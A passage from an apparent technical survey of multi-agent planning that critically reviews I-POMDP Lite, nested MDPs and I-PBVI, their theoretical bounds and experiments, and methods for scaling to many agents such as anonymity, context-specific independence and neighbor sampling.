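The tiger game also shows how much the choice of belief update matters. Under the 2013 update, i sees j listen, an action to which it had given probability zero in both states, so the update divides by zero. Suppose that the prediction instead gives listening a probability of 0.05 in each state, as a softmax rule might. After two growls from the left, agent i's belief that the tiger is on the left depends on the version:

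| Version of the update | Belief in "left" |
|---|---|
| Agent i sees j listen both times | 0.97 |
| Agent i sums over j's actions and hears only growls | 0.86 |
| Agent i sums over j's actions and hears no creak either time | 0.92 |

In the last case, i infers from the silence that j may have listened on that turn. It still starts the next turn with a probability of only 0.05 that j will listen, because its belief doesn't record how j has behaved.

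### Information, messages and deception

An agent that sees the state gains nothing from looking or listening. If such an action has any drawback and no other benefit, a nested MDP gives it probability zero. I-POMDP Lite therefore cannot predict that j will pause to find something out, and i may misinterpret the pause when it happens. Suppose a driver, j, slows down at a blind junction to check for traffic. A Lite agent would infer that j has already spotted a car, since a driver who knew the road was clear would keep going.

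Communication disappears for the same reason. Agent i has no reason to tell j where the tiger is, because it assumes that j already knows. Messages from j are also useless to i. In the nested MDP, j believes that i sees the state too, so j would never send a message if doing so reduced its reward. If sending messages doesn't affect its reward, they are all equally good for j, and it chooses among them at random. Agent i therefore predicts the same probability for the message "left" wherever the tiger is, so hearing it does not change i's belief. In Gmytrasiewicz's example of two friendly players, j's sincere message would leave i's belief at 0.60 instead of raising it to 0.69.

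An agent can be deceived only if it can hold a false belief. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which studies how agents can protect themselves from deceptive opponents, keeps the nested beliefs that I-POMDP Lite drops. In its numbering, a level-1 agent infers what a level-0 agent believes, so it can consider how its own actions might change those beliefs.

A Lite agent models the other agent as having no such beliefs to influence. If the sender in the earlier persuasion example planned with Lite, it would expect the player to ignore every signal and choose the safe door. It would therefore see no benefit in sending its partly misleading signal, even to a player it could easily mislead.

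## What I-POMDP Lite guarantees and how it performed

The tiger game shows that I-POMDP Lite can fail badly when the other agent, j, cannot see the state. How much this matters in other problems depends on how differently j would act if it could see the state, and on how much the subject agent, i, loses by predicting j wrongly. Hoang and Low prove a theorem about each factor. They also tested their methods against a scripted driver, soccer players and opponents in abstract zero-sum games.

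### How much seeing the state is worth to j

Theorem 1 compares two level-0 agents, both of whom treat i's actions as random. One sees the state s, and the other has only a belief b. The theorem applies if, for some small number ε,

- the second agent's belief gives s a probability of at least 1 − ε,
- every combination of a state and two actions leads to one particular next state with probability at least 1 − ε/2, and
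- j's next observation is predictable with at least that same probability.

Each action aⱼ is then worth nearly the same to both agents:

|Q(s, aⱼ) − Q(b, aⱼ)| ≤ ε · O((Rmax − Rmin) / (1 − γ))

Here Q is the expected total reward for taking aⱼ first and acting optimally afterwards, Rmax and Rmin are j's highest and lowest rewards, and O stands for an unspecified constant factor.

The proof uses a hypothetical third agent that sees the state once and relies on its sensors from then on. Its values differ from the second agent's only because the second may be wrong about the current state, with probability at most ε. On the next step, the likely state and the likely observation occur together with probability at least (1 − ε/2)², which is more than 1 − ε. The third agent is then still nearly certain of the state, so the same argument applies to the rest of the plan.

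The constant matters, because j can lose track of the state at any step and these risks add up. Working through the proof with the constants included gives a bound of

ε (1 + γ)(Rmax − Rmin) / (1 − γ)².

The two values cannot differ by more than (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.95, ε must be below 0.026, so j's actions and observations must be at least 98.7% predictable. A growl that is 85% accurate implies an ε of 0.3, which makes the bound almost 12 times the largest possible difference.

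The theorem would not apply to the tiger game even if hearing were perfect. Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door, so no next state has a probability above 0.5. A player with perfect hearing must listen before each opening and earns 4.5 per turn on average, compared with 10 for a player who sees the tiger. Lite would predict that the player opens a door every turn, which would be wrong on half the turns.

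Even a small bound limits only the difference in values, but Lite has to predict actions. If j's best action beats every other action by more than twice the bound, both versions of j will choose it. If two actions are nearly tied, a tiny difference in value can lead the two versions to choose differently. Hoang and Low therefore only conjecture that the two policies become more alike as sensors and actions become more accurate.

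The theorem also covers only level 0. A level-1 agent j responds to a predicted policy for i, so when two of i's actions are nearly tied, a small error could change i's predicted action and completely change j's best response. Small errors at level 0 may therefore become large ones at higher levels.

### How much a wrong prediction costs i

Theorem 4 concerns i's own reward. Define the prediction error εₚ as the largest difference, over all states and all of j's actions, between the true probability of an action and the probability that i predicts. If i plans n steps ahead, its loss compared with planning on j's true strategy is at most

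2 εₚ |Aⱼ| Rmax [ γⁿ⁻¹ + (1/(1 − γ)) · (1 + 3γ|Ωᵢ|/(1 − γ)) ]

where Rmax is now i's highest reward. The bound is linear in εₚ, so halving the error halves the guaranteed maximum loss. Hoang and Low see this as a strong reason to look for better ways of predicting other agents.

However, the factor in front of εₚ is very large. With a discount factor of 0.95, three actions for j, eight observations for i, rewards between 0 and 1, and a long horizon, a wrong prediction can distort i's immediate reward by 3εₚ and the future value of each of the 24 combinations of j's action and i's observation by 60εₚ. With the future errors discounted by one step, the total is 1,371εₚ. Over an unlimited future, the errors add up to 20 times that, or 27,420εₚ.

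This sum enters the proof twice, once for the gap between the best possible reward and the reward i expects, and once for the gap between that expected reward and the reward i receives. This gives a bound of 54,840εₚ. Since total reward cannot exceed 20, the bound is informative only for εₚ below about 0.0004. If j departs from its predicted action once in a hundred visits to some state, the bound allows a loss of 548.

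The bound is looser than necessary because the proof adds a separate error for every observation, although the probabilities of all the observations sum to 1. Bounding these errors together removes |Ωᵢ| from the formula and reduces the factor to 6,960. Prediction errors would still have to be below about 0.003. A nested MDP usually predicts one action with certainty or splits the probability equally among a few, so it will rarely be that accurate unless j uses the predicted policy.

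Theorem 4 also assumes that j's true strategy depends only on the state. An opponent with noisy sensors acts on its belief, so it may do different things in the same state. The theorem therefore does not cover this opponent, for whom Lite's assumption is also false. Combining Theorem 4 with Theorem 1 does not extend the guarantee to this opponent, because Theorem 1 bounds differences in value and Theorem 4 needs a bound on differences in action probabilities.

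The proof also implicitly assumes that agent i updates its belief using j's true strategy, although i chooses its actions using the predicted one. A real I-POMDP Lite agent has only the prediction for both. In the tiger game, much of the loss in performance came from the belief update.

### Driving and soccer with a visible state

Two of the experiments tested nested MDPs alone, in games where both players see everything. In the first, an autonomous car drives north through an intersection while a human-driven car crosses from the west. The intersection is a 7 × 7 grid, and each car can slow down, go forward, go fast, or move forward to the left or right. A state records both cars' positions and speeds, so there are more than 18,000 states. Every action carries a penalty of 1, and an accident carries a penalty of 100.

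Hoang and Low ran 800 episodes for each of levels 0, 1 and 2. They scored each level on its accident rate and average delay combined, with one accident per hundred crossings counting as much as three extra actions per crossing. Levels 1 and 2 scored better on average than level 0, which treats the other car as random.

The "human" driver was a script that estimated how likely each of its actions was to cause an accident on the next step, assuming that the autonomous car moved at random, and usually chose one of the safest. This is close to the level-0 reasoner that a level-1 nested MDP assumes. The experiment shows, as Hoang and Low also conclude, that the prediction helps when it is roughly right, but a real driver might reason differently.

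The soccer experiment used a wider range of opponents. Two players move on a 4 × 5 grid, and one of them has the ball. A player who steps into the opponent's square loses the ball, and a player who carries it into the goal scores a point. A level-1 nested MDP competed with an ordinary MDP planner and with Nash-Q, a method by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman that plays a Nash equilibrium strategy. Each match continued until the two sides had scored 10,000 goals between them:

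| Opponent | Goals by Nash-Q | Goals by nested MDP | Goals by MDP planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-Q | 4,970 | 4,955 | 2,393 |
| MDP planner | 7,602 | 7,558 | 4,983 |
| Random player | 9,771 | 9,936 | 9,770 |
| Hand-built rules | 5,575 | 6,069 | 2,880 |

With 10,000 goals, chance typically moves a score near 5,000 by about 50. The nested MDP and Nash-Q therefore did equally well against the first two opponents, and the nested MDP did clearly better against the other two. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guards against the strongest possible opponent, so it does not take full advantage of a weak one.

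Against the MDP planner, the nested MDP's advantage over Nash-Q was larger than the goal counts suggest. Earlier goals are worth more under the discount factor of 0.9, and the nested MDP finished its match in about 54,000 moves, while Nash-Q took about 74,000. The nested MDP's lead over the planner grew by 9.5 goals per 100 moves, compared with 7.0 for Nash-Q.

The hand-built opponent is the most useful test because its rules for scoring and blocking did not come from any level of the hierarchy. The nested MDP won 61% of the goals against it, so a prediction can be useful without being exact. The MDP planner won only 29%, because it assumed its opponent moved at random and defended poorly.

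### Zero-sum games with noisy observations

The main experiment compared I-POMDP Lite with I-PBVI, which plans over a finite list of beliefs that j could reach. Both played zero-sum games with ten states, three actions and eight observations per player. Six states each usually produced a unique observation, and the other four formed two pairs that each shared an observation. Each match lasted 40 stages with a discount factor of 0.95, and the scores are averages over 1,000 matches.

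The opponents were both at level 0. One was a POMDP agent with noisy sensors, which is what I-PBVI assumes, and the other was an MDP agent who saw the state, which is what Lite assumes. Hoang and Low also gave I-PBVI the opponent's true starting belief. The results were:

| Planner and horizon | Score against POMDP opponent | Score against MDP opponent | Planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-PBVI, 2 steps | 13.33 ± 1.75 | −37.88 ± 1.74 | 177.35 |
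| I-PBVI, 3 steps | out of memory | out of memory | more than 10 hours |
| Lite, 1 step | 15.22 ± 1.81 | 15.18 ± 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Lite, 3 steps | 17.40 ± 1.71 | 24.23 ± 1.54 | 0.45 |
| Lite, 8 steps | 17.42 ± 1.70 | 24.66 ± 1.54 | 17.11 |
| Lite, 10 steps | 17.43 ± 1.70 | 24.67 ± 1.55 | 24.38 |

The discount weights over 40 stages add up to about 17.4, so Lite's best score against the POMDP opponent averages 1 point per stage. I-PBVI earned about 0.8 points per stage against that opponent and lost about 2.2 per stage against the MDP opponent. Lite planned five times as far ahead as I-PBVI in a seventh of the time.

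I-POMDP Lite did better against the opponent that could see more. That opponent, a level-0 MDP agent, sees the state but assumes that i moves at random. I-POMDP Lite predicts its actions exactly, so seeing the state did not protect it. An opponent that saw the state and also reasoned about i might have been much harder to beat.

In a second game, each state had its own observation, which the players received with a probability of at least 0.8:

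| Planner and horizon | Score against POMDP opponent | Score against MDP opponent | Planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-PBVI, 2 steps | 5.70 ± 1.67 | −9.62 ± 1.50 | 815.28 |
| Lite, 1 step | 11.18 ± 1.75 | 20.25 ± 1.53 | 0.03 |
| Lite, 3 steps | 14.89 ± 1.79 | 27.49 ± 1.53 | 0.95 |
| Lite, 8 steps | 14.99 ± 1.79 | 26.91 ± 1.55 | 24.10 |
| Lite, 10 steps | 15.01 ± 1.79 | 26.91 ± 1.55 | 33.74 |

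I-PBVI again ran out of memory at three steps.

Hoang and Low then returned to the first game with a hybrid opponent. At each stage, the opponent learned the exact state with probability p and followed the MDP policy; otherwise, it followed the POMDP policy. As p rose, I-PBVI's score fell quickly and I-POMDP Lite's lead grew.

In a larger game, with 100 states and 20 observations per player, I-POMDP Lite planned 100 steps ahead in about six and a half hours, and its planning time grew linearly with the horizon. I-PBVI could not finish a two-step plan in 12 hours. If it started from eleven beliefs, as its interactive-state counts in the smaller games imply, it would have needed about four million interactive states. In a ten-state game with a horizon of ten, raising the reasoning level k made no significant difference to Lite's planning time, because solving i's own POMDP took most of that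 time.

### Why Lite scored higher

Lite outperformed I-PBVI against the POMDP opponent, even though I-PBVI had the correct kind of opponent model and Lite did not. Hoang and Low's main reasons are that Lite can plan further ahead and that an opponent with fairly accurate sensors behaves much like one that sees the state.

Look-ahead cannot fully explain Lite's performance. With a horizon of one step, Lite takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward. It still scored about the same as I-PBVI in the first game and almost twice as much in the second, although I-PBVI planned two steps ahead. Extending Lite's horizon from one step to three raised its score against the POMDP opponent in the first game by about two points, but extending it from three to ten added only 0.03.

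The second reason relies on Theorem 1, which is too weak to support it here. When observations are 80% accurate, ε is 0.4 and the bound is more than 15 times the largest possible difference in value. The scores do not fit the explanation well either. If the POMDP opponent behaved like the MDP opponent, Lite should have earned about the same against both, but its scores differed by 7.2 points in the first game and by 11.9 in the second, where better sensors should have made the difference smaller.

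Hoang and Low point out that Lite's lead over I-PBVI against the POMDP opponent grew from 4.1 points to 9.3 when the observations improved. But the extra observations also gave I-PBVI about 55% more interactive states, which may have made its approximation worse. Lite's own score against this opponent fell by 2.4 points.

The most likely explanation is that I-PBVI's plans were poor. An agent that solved the full I-POMDP exactly, with the right model of the POMDP opponent and the same horizon, could not do worse than Lite on average. The results therefore favor Lite over I-PBVI under a tight memory limit, but they provide little evidence on whether nested beliefs are worth having when a planner can handle them. Comparing both methods with an exact solution of a smaller game would have separated these two questions.

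The score of −37.88 has a different cause. I-PBVI considered only opponents with noisy sensors, and knowing the opponent's starting belief did not help against one who saw the state at every stage. This result shows the risk of leaving opponents who see the state out of the prior. I-POMDP Lite makes the opposite mistake by considering only those opponents.

I-PBVI was also the only other planner in these games. Hoang and Low chose it because earlier work had reported it as the best approximate method, but by then Sonu and Doshi's controllers had earned twice as much as I-PBVI in the tiger game at level 1. Comparing Lite with a POMDP planner that treated the opponent as noise would have shown how much of Lite's score came from predicting the opponent at all.

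The choice of opponents favored Lite too. Most states could be identified from the observations they produced, so even the POMDP opponent was seldom badly informed. None of the tests included an opponent who must stop to gather information, a partner who needs to be told something, or a rival whom agent i could benefit from misleading. Hoang and Low's evidence supports their advice to assume that a rival observes the state accurately when it probably does, but it does not show how much the assumption worsens performance when the rival can observe little.

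### Later comparisons

Later researchers mostly compared Lite with simpler methods. In *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (2016), Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues used it for teams of two to five agents fighting wildfires. An agent that runs out of water or chemicals has to leave for a while, and the others cannot see its supply level. The best version of the planner learned how quickly these supplies change. With five agents, the team averaged 103.7 points, compared with 56.0 for agents that picked a nearby fire at random.

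Each agent on these teams used Lite, so each wrongly assumed that its neighbors could see the state. The agents still coordinated fairly well, which is some evidence that the assumption can be harmless among teammates. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared their planner only with agents that followed the simple rule, acted at random or did nothing, so a planner with nested beliefs might have done better.

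Eck and colleagues, who combined Lite with tree search for much larger teams, tried to include I-PBVI, but with ten agents it had produced no usable policy after almost a week. They instead mainly compared Lite with a nested MDP planner, which assumes that every agent, including the subject agent i, sees the state. Lite earned significantly more reward in four of five set-ups and about the same in the other. This supports having i keep a belief about the state, but both planners assume that the other agents see it.

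Zhang and Doshi tested an I-POMDP Lite planner on grids where two robots look for gold behind doors. The planner used an approximation called QMDP, which plans as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. It succeeded in 86% of tasks on a 6 × 6 grid and 69% on a 12 × 12 grid. IA2C, a learning method that has no model of the environment, succeeded in 94% and 33%, with very large variation between runs. The planner did worse on larger grids because it more often chose to listen instead of move.

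They also trained a neural network to imitate this planner and then removed the part that predicts the other robot. The network's success rate on the small grid fell from 85% to 74%, but it opened a wrong door in fewer tasks, 11% instead of 24%. The other robot followed a nested MDP policy in these tasks, so Lite's assumption about it was true.

Schwartz's comparison, in which Lite lost to the nested tree search I-NTMCP, comes closest to testing Lite against a good planner with nested beliefs. It reverses the 2013 result and suggests that Lite originally succeeded in large part because I-PBVI was weak. The comparison is also limited, since *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* notes that researchers had demonstrated planners of this kind only where the other agent's type is known.

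Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues returned to nested beliefs for the wildfire problem in their 2022 paper, *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems*. They wanted agents to warn one another when they were low on supplies, which Lite agents have no reason to do. Nested beliefs alone were not enough, because a standard level-0 agent ignores messages. A level-1 agent therefore sees no reason to send any, and neither does an agent at any higher level.

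Kakarlapudi and colleagues solved this by letting level-0 agents treat each message as a sign of what its sender is doing. Communication then raised rewards significantly in several situations, and agents sent fewer messages when the penalty for sending them increased.

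## How the number of agents limits these methods

The definition of an I-POMDP allows any number of other agents, but most of the experiments described so far included only one. If each of N other agents has |M| possible models, there are

|S| · |M|ᴺ

interactive states. The subject agent, i, also has to consider |A|ᴺ combinations of the others' actions, where |A| is the number of actions each of them can take.

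### Where the exponential growth comes from

In the two-step tiger game, each other player's beliefs reduce to five classes. With one other player, there are ten interactive states and three possible actions for that player. With four other players, there are 1,250 interactive states and 81 combinations of their actions. With ten, there are about 20 million interactive states and 59,049 combinations.

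The tables that describe the problem grow too. The transition function has a probability for each old state, new state, action of i and combination of the others' actions, for a total of |S|²|Aᵢ||A|ᴺ entries. The observation and reward tables also contain the factor |A|ᴺ. With 27 states, nine actions for i and four for each other agent, the transition table has 6.7 million entries for five other agents and 6.9 billion for ten. An exact belief update also sums over combinations of models, so its running time includes the factors |M|ᴺ and |A|ᴺ.

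I-POMDP Lite removes the factor |M|ᴺ. Agent i's belief covers only physical states, and the number of nested MDPs grows linearly with the number of agents. But solving each of those MDPs, and i's own POMDP, still requires averaging over all |A|ᴺ combinations of actions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this approach with five agents, but Eck and colleagues could not get it to work with ten.

The full I-POMDP framework had reached a similar limit. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, by Ekhlas Sonu, Yingke Chen and Prashant Doshi, gives five agents in total as the best result then known for problems without special structure. I-BPI, which represents the other agents as controllers, had solved a version of the tiger problem with four other players. Controllers make |M| smaller but leave N in the exponent, so planning with many more agents requires exploiting some regularity in the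 problem.

### Separate beliefs about each agent

The belief is the easiest part to shrink. Instead of a probability for every combination of models, i can store a belief about the physical state and, for each state, a separate belief about each agent:

b(s, m₁, …, m_N) = Pr(s) · Pr(m₁ | s) · … · Pr(m_N | s)

This factored belief takes |S| + N|S||M| numbers. For ten other tiger players, that is 102 instead of about 20 million.

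The factoring keeps the link between the tiger's position and j's belief because each separate belief depends on the state. In the earlier two-player example, it correctly gives a probability of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 that the tiger is on the left and j's belief is 0.85. It is also exact for several players who have only listened, since each player's hearing errors are independent of the others'.

The factoring becomes inexact once the tiger moves. Suppose j and k each hear a growl, the tiger moves to a random side without their noticing, and each hears another growl. Agent i considered both sides equally likely before the move. If the tiger is now on the left, j and k each have a 0.425 probability of being confident enough to open the right-hand door. Under a factored belief, the probability that both are this confident is 0.425², or 0.18. The correct probability is 0.27, because the first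 growls that j and k heard came from the same place. Adding the tiger's previous position to the physical state would fix this, but the state would have to grow with every further move.

Deliberate coordination causes much larger errors. Suppose an organiser tosses a coin to choose one of two sites and sends all 1,000 protestors there. The police correctly believe that each protestor is equally likely to go to either site. A factored belief predicts about 500 at each, with less than a 0.2% chance of more than 550 at either one. In fact, all 1,000 arrive at the same site. Correlated errors, unlike independent ones, do not average out as a crowd grows. Sonu, Chen and Doshi suggest adding models that contain a correlating device, such as the coin toss. This requires the designer to know that the protestors might be coordinating.

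### Counting actions instead of tracking who took them

A factored belief saves memory, but a direct update still sums over every combination of the other agents' models and actions. Often the outcome depends only on how many agents take each action. For example, if fire crews are identical, any 30 of them attacking a blaze will have the same effect.

Sonu, Chen and Doshi call this property frame-action anonymity. It holds if swapping actions among agents with the same frame never changes i's transition probabilities, observation probabilities or rewards. The planner can then replace joint actions with configurations, which count how many agents of each frame take each action. For n agents of one frame with m actions, the number of configurations is

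(n + m − 1)! / (n! (m − 1)!)

Fifty agents with four actions have 4⁵⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, joint actions but only 23,426 configurations.

The agents may still hold different beliefs and behave differently. Agent i predicts each one separately and then works out the probability of each total. The algorithm adds one agent at a time. Suppose three protestors go to a site with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probabilities for the size of the crowd develop as follows:

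| Protestors included so far | Nobody goes | One goes | Two go | Three go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
| Two | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Three | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The 0.49 is the sum of the probabilities of two cases. Either exactly one of the first two protestors goes and the third stays away (0.5 × 0.9), or neither of the first two goes and the third does (0.4 × 0.1). With 1,000 protestors, the last row would have 1,001 entries, whereas a list of every combination of choices would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

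Even with configurations, agent i has to keep updating its beliefs about the other agents' models, because to predict the next count it needs to know what each agent is likely to do. The problem therefore does not reduce to an ordinary POMDP with the counts added to the state.

Anonymity fails when agents have distinct roles. In an operating theatre, the result depends on whether the surgeon or the anaesthetist makes the incision. Each role needs its own frame, and the total number of configurations is the product of the numbers for each frame. Fifty agents split into two frames of 25 have 10.7 million configurations. If ten of the agents are specialists with different roles and the other 40 are interchangeable, there are about 13 billion. With 50 different roles, every frame contains one agent, and the count returns to 4⁵⁰.

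### Ignoring actions that make no difference

A planner can reduce the counts further if most actions are irrelevant in most situations, a property called context-specific independence. Sonu, Chen and Doshi illustrate it with police who must keep order at three protest sites. Each site has low, medium or high intensity, which gives 27 states. The police have two riot-control troops and choose a site for each, which gives nine actions. Each protestor is either peaceful or disruptive and has four actions. Two troops at a site are enough to calm any protest, but a protest without adequate policing escalates.

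The outcome at one site depends on how many protestors of each kind protest there. Movements between the other two sites don't affect it. If both troops are at the site, the protest will calm down whatever the protestors do.

The planner records these facts in a frame-action hypergraph. Each edge joins three nodes instead of the usual two: a context, an action and a frame. For rewards, the context is a state and an action of i. For transitions it also includes the next state, and for observations it also includes an observation. An edge means that agents with that frame affect the outcome in that context when they take that action. The planner counts all other actions together as one dummy action.

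A group of 500 peaceful and 500 disruptive protestors has more than 10⁶⁰² joint actions. Anonymity reduces these to about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ configurations, which is still far too many. For a single site, the planner needs only the number of each kind protesting there, which leaves 501² = 251,001 possibilities.

Neither step is an approximation if the problem has the required structure. Sonu, Chen and Doshi prove that the Bellman equation remains exact, and they checked this against a planner that used joint actions. Both planners found policies with the same expected value in every case:

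| Protestors | Steps | Time with joint actions | Time with configurations | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 s | 0.55 s | 77.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 s | 0.56 s | 77.34 |
| 4 | 2 | 39 s | 0.57 s | 76.96 |
| 5 | 2 | 603 s | 0.60 s | 76.88 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 s | 17 s | 222.42 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,480 s | 18 s | 221.77 |

Adding a fifth protestor multiplied the time to compute a two-step plan with joint actions by about 15. At that rate, planning for ten protestors would take about 17 years. With configurations, adding protestors hardly changed the time, but adding a third step multiplied it by about 30. Configurations ease the curse of dimensionality but not the curse of history, because the police have nine actions and eight observations, so each belief still leads to 72 others.

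For larger crowds, Sonu, Chen and Doshi therefore sampled the observations, as in the particle-filter planner described earlier. With more than 1,000 protestors, planning three steps ahead took 4.5 hours and four steps took about seven. They summarize the planning time as about six hours.

This was a large advance on five agents, but the protestors were simple. The planner modelled each one as a POMDP agent, which treats everyone else as noise, so the police reasoned at level 1. The experiments measured speed and did not test how much the police gained by modelling the crowd. Going from two protestors to five changed the expected value by less than 1%, and the experiments did not include police who ignored the protestors' beliefs for comparison. The later journal version, *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2017), considers more than a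 thousand agents who each plan at their own level, but claims this scaling only for "certain agent populations".

Context-specific independence does not hold when every part of a problem affects every other part. If protestors followed the other sites on their phones and trouble at one site spread to the rest, what happened next at each site would depend on the counts at all three. The number of relevant configurations would then rise back towards 4.4 × 10¹⁴.

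Other planners use independence between agents instead of between individual actions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues drew an interaction graph for their wildfire teams, with an edge between two agents only if one's actions could affect the other's reward. An agent then needs to model only its neighbors in the graph. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) adapts the I-POMDP belief update and value iteration to agents that collaborate over a network.

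### Agents that leave and return

Fire crews leave to refill, so the set of agents that i has to predict changes during the task. This makes the crews an open agent system. I-POMDP work on such systems covers agents that leave and come back, but not new agents that join.

Agent i usually cannot see who has left. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried two ways to handle this. In the post hoc method, i predicts that its neighbor j is still fighting until the evidence suggests otherwise. Suppose a fire shrinks with probability 0.9 if both agents fight it and 0.1 if i fights alone. If i initially gives j a 0.2 probability of being away and the fire fails to shrink, that probability rises to 0.69. If the fire fails to shrink on the next turn too, and j's status has not changed, it rises to 0.95, but by then i has wasted two turns. Agent i also cannot tell from this evidence whether j is absent or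 has decided to do nothing.

In the predictive method, agent i learns how quickly its neighbors use up their supplies. It keeps running counts of changes in supply level, much as a fictitious-play agent counts actions, and uses the counts to predict departures. In the experiments, agents collected these counts while acting at random for 30 trials of 100 steps.

With five agents, the post hoc method earned 87.5 points per team and the predictive method earned 103.7. Average fire intensity, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.22 with the post hoc method and 1.03 with the predictive one. Agents using the predictive method were about 28 times as likely to save their supplies when there was a fire they could have fought, which let them wait until a partner was available. In the two-agent set-ups, the difference in reward was small and not statistically significant.

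Tracking which neighbors are present becomes harder as teams grow. With forty neighbors, adding a yes-or-no presence variable for each one to the physical state would multiply the number of states by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Eck and colleagues instead put the presence variable inside agent i's model of each neighbor, so the problem grows only linearly with the number of neighbors.

Moving the variable does not reduce the number of combinations by itself. A joint belief over 40 models with two versions each would still need 2⁴⁰ entries. The saving depends on tracking the models separately or, as Eck and colleagues do, representing the belief with a set of samples. The change also reintroduces a little of the uncertainty that Lite had removed, since agent i is again uncertain about part of each neighbor's model, though about the neighbor's presence and not its beliefs.

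### Modelling a sample of the neighbors

Even linear growth slows a planner that has only a few seconds per move. Eck and colleagues reduce the work further with a method from opinion polling, in which agent i models a sample of its neighbors and assumes that the rest choose actions in similar proportions.

Suppose N neighbors share a frame, and i wants its estimate of the proportion taking each action to be within e of the true one. It has to model at least

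n ≥ N q / (N − 1 + q), with q = (t / 2e)²

neighbors, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence level and on n. The formula assumes the hardest case, in which half the neighbors take the action. For 50 neighbors and 95% confidence, i needs to model 34 to get within 0.1 and 18 to get within 0.2. The saving is greater in larger groups, as it is in polling. With 1,000 neighbors, about 90 are enough to get within 0.1.

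I-POMCP for open systems is a version of the Monte Carlo tree search method POMCP. If it models 34 of 50 neighbors and 17 of those 34 would fight a certain fire, it gives each of the 50 a probability of 0.5 of fighting it and draws a configuration at random. It does this at every step of a simulated game, which also includes agents leaving and returning. The running time of each simulated game grows linearly with the number of modelled neighbors.

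When agents of the same frame can take different actions, the sampling procedure favors those with more options, such as crews that can reach several fires. Eck and colleagues see this as an advantage because these agents are the most influential and the hardest to predict. But favoring them can make the sample less representative, and it departs from the random sampling that the theorem assumes.

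They also bound how much reward i can lose. The bound has the same form as Hoang and Low's Theorem 4, with the number of configurations in place of the number of j's actions. With 23,426 configurations and the earlier example's figures (discount factor 0.95, eight observations and rewards between 0 and 1), the bound is about 430 million times the error in the configuration probabilities. Total reward cannot exceed 20, so the bound is informative only if every probability is accurate to within about 0.00000005. The case for sampling therefore depends on the experiments, not on this bound.

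### Wildfires with up to 50 agents

Eck and colleagues tested the planner on five wildfire set-ups. Putting out a small, large or huge fire took at least 10, 20 or 30 agents together and earned 20, 40 or 60 points. An agent lost 100 points for fighting a fire that did not exist or trying to fight one without supplies. Some set-ups included helicopters, which were twice as effective as ground crews and had their own frame. With 40 to 50 agents, the set-ups had between 2.95 × 10²¹ and 1.27 × 10³⁰ joint actions, but only 15,256 to 9,662,576 configurations.

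The planner had 5 seconds to search in four of the set-ups and 20 seconds in the other. Its behavior differed most from the nested MDP planner's in the set-up with the most shared fires, where the nested MDP agents never put out a fire. That set-up was symmetrical, so no fire looked better than another, and the agents chose among them at random.

In the four more complicated set-ups, agents earned higher rewards when they modelled fewer neighbors. Each simulated game took less time, so the planner could run more of them, and this improved the search enough to outweigh the less accurate predictions. Sampling also happened to break the symmetry in the set-up where the nested MDP had failed, because it biased agents towards one of the fires. In the simplest set-up, modelling fewer neighbors lowered rewards. The planner could already run enough simulations with all the neighbors included, so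 leaving some out only made its predictions less accurate.

### When one agent decides the outcome

Sampling works badly when the result depends on one agent. Suppose 50 crews of the same type can reach a fire, only one of them still has water, and i needs that crew's help. A sample of 34 leaves it out 32% of the time, and i then expects no help. If the sample includes it, i estimates that one crew in 34 will fight, and the random draw still produces no helper 22% of the time. Both estimates are well within 0.1 of the true proportion, so the theorem's guarantee holds, but it does not ensure that i accounts for the one crew it needs.

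A similar problem arises when a task needs a minimum number of agents. If exactly 30 of 50 neighbors will fight a fire that needs 30, they are certain to reduce it. A planner that uses the correct proportion, 60%, but draws each neighbor's action independently calculates only a 56% chance that enough of them will fight it.

If a crucial agent is the only one with its frame, i must model it, because the formula requires a sample of one from a group of one. Agent i must also model any agent that is the only one able to take some action, since the procedure samples separately for each action. The method can fail when the crucial agent differs from the others only in its current situation.

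Kakarlapudi and colleagues let agents send messages reporting whether they had supplies, were running low or had run out. In two of their three set-ups, communication helped agents tackle a shared fire together before turning to smaller ones. In the third, one fire needed all three agents and two smaller fires needed two each. Messages led more agents to start with the big fire, but the attempt failed whenever one of them ran out of supplies or switched to another fire. Meanwhile, the smaller fires burned out, and the agents received significantly less reward than agents that could not communicate.

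The messages were not always accurate either. As the task went on, they matched the sender's intended action more closely than its supplies. A level-1 agent expected its neighbors to take messages literally, so it sent whichever message would lead them to the fire it preferred.

Communication brings back exponential growth, because agent i must plan for every combination of messages. With three neighbors, four possible messages (including silence) and two observations, each action can lead to 2 × 4³ = 128 different beliefs. With 49 neighbors, there could be more than 10²⁹. Kakarlapudi and colleagues tested only small teams, where they expected communication to matter most, and left larger teams to future work.

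### Other planners for dozens of agents

If agents can share all their observations, they don't need beliefs about one another's beliefs. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) studies this case, with instant, error-free communication and a central planner that chooses every agent's actions. Its algorithms handled 64 agents in a firefighting problem, up from 10, but only six in the RockSample problem, up from two. So even under central control, the number of agents a method can handle depends heavily on the problem.

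A planner that controls only one agent cannot rely on this. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) compares 13 such planners on grids where between 2 and 50 agents each try to reach a goal without colliding. Every agent sees all positions, so the only hidden information is the other agents' goals and how they choose their moves. Agent i considers one possible policy for each empty square that might be another agent's goal.

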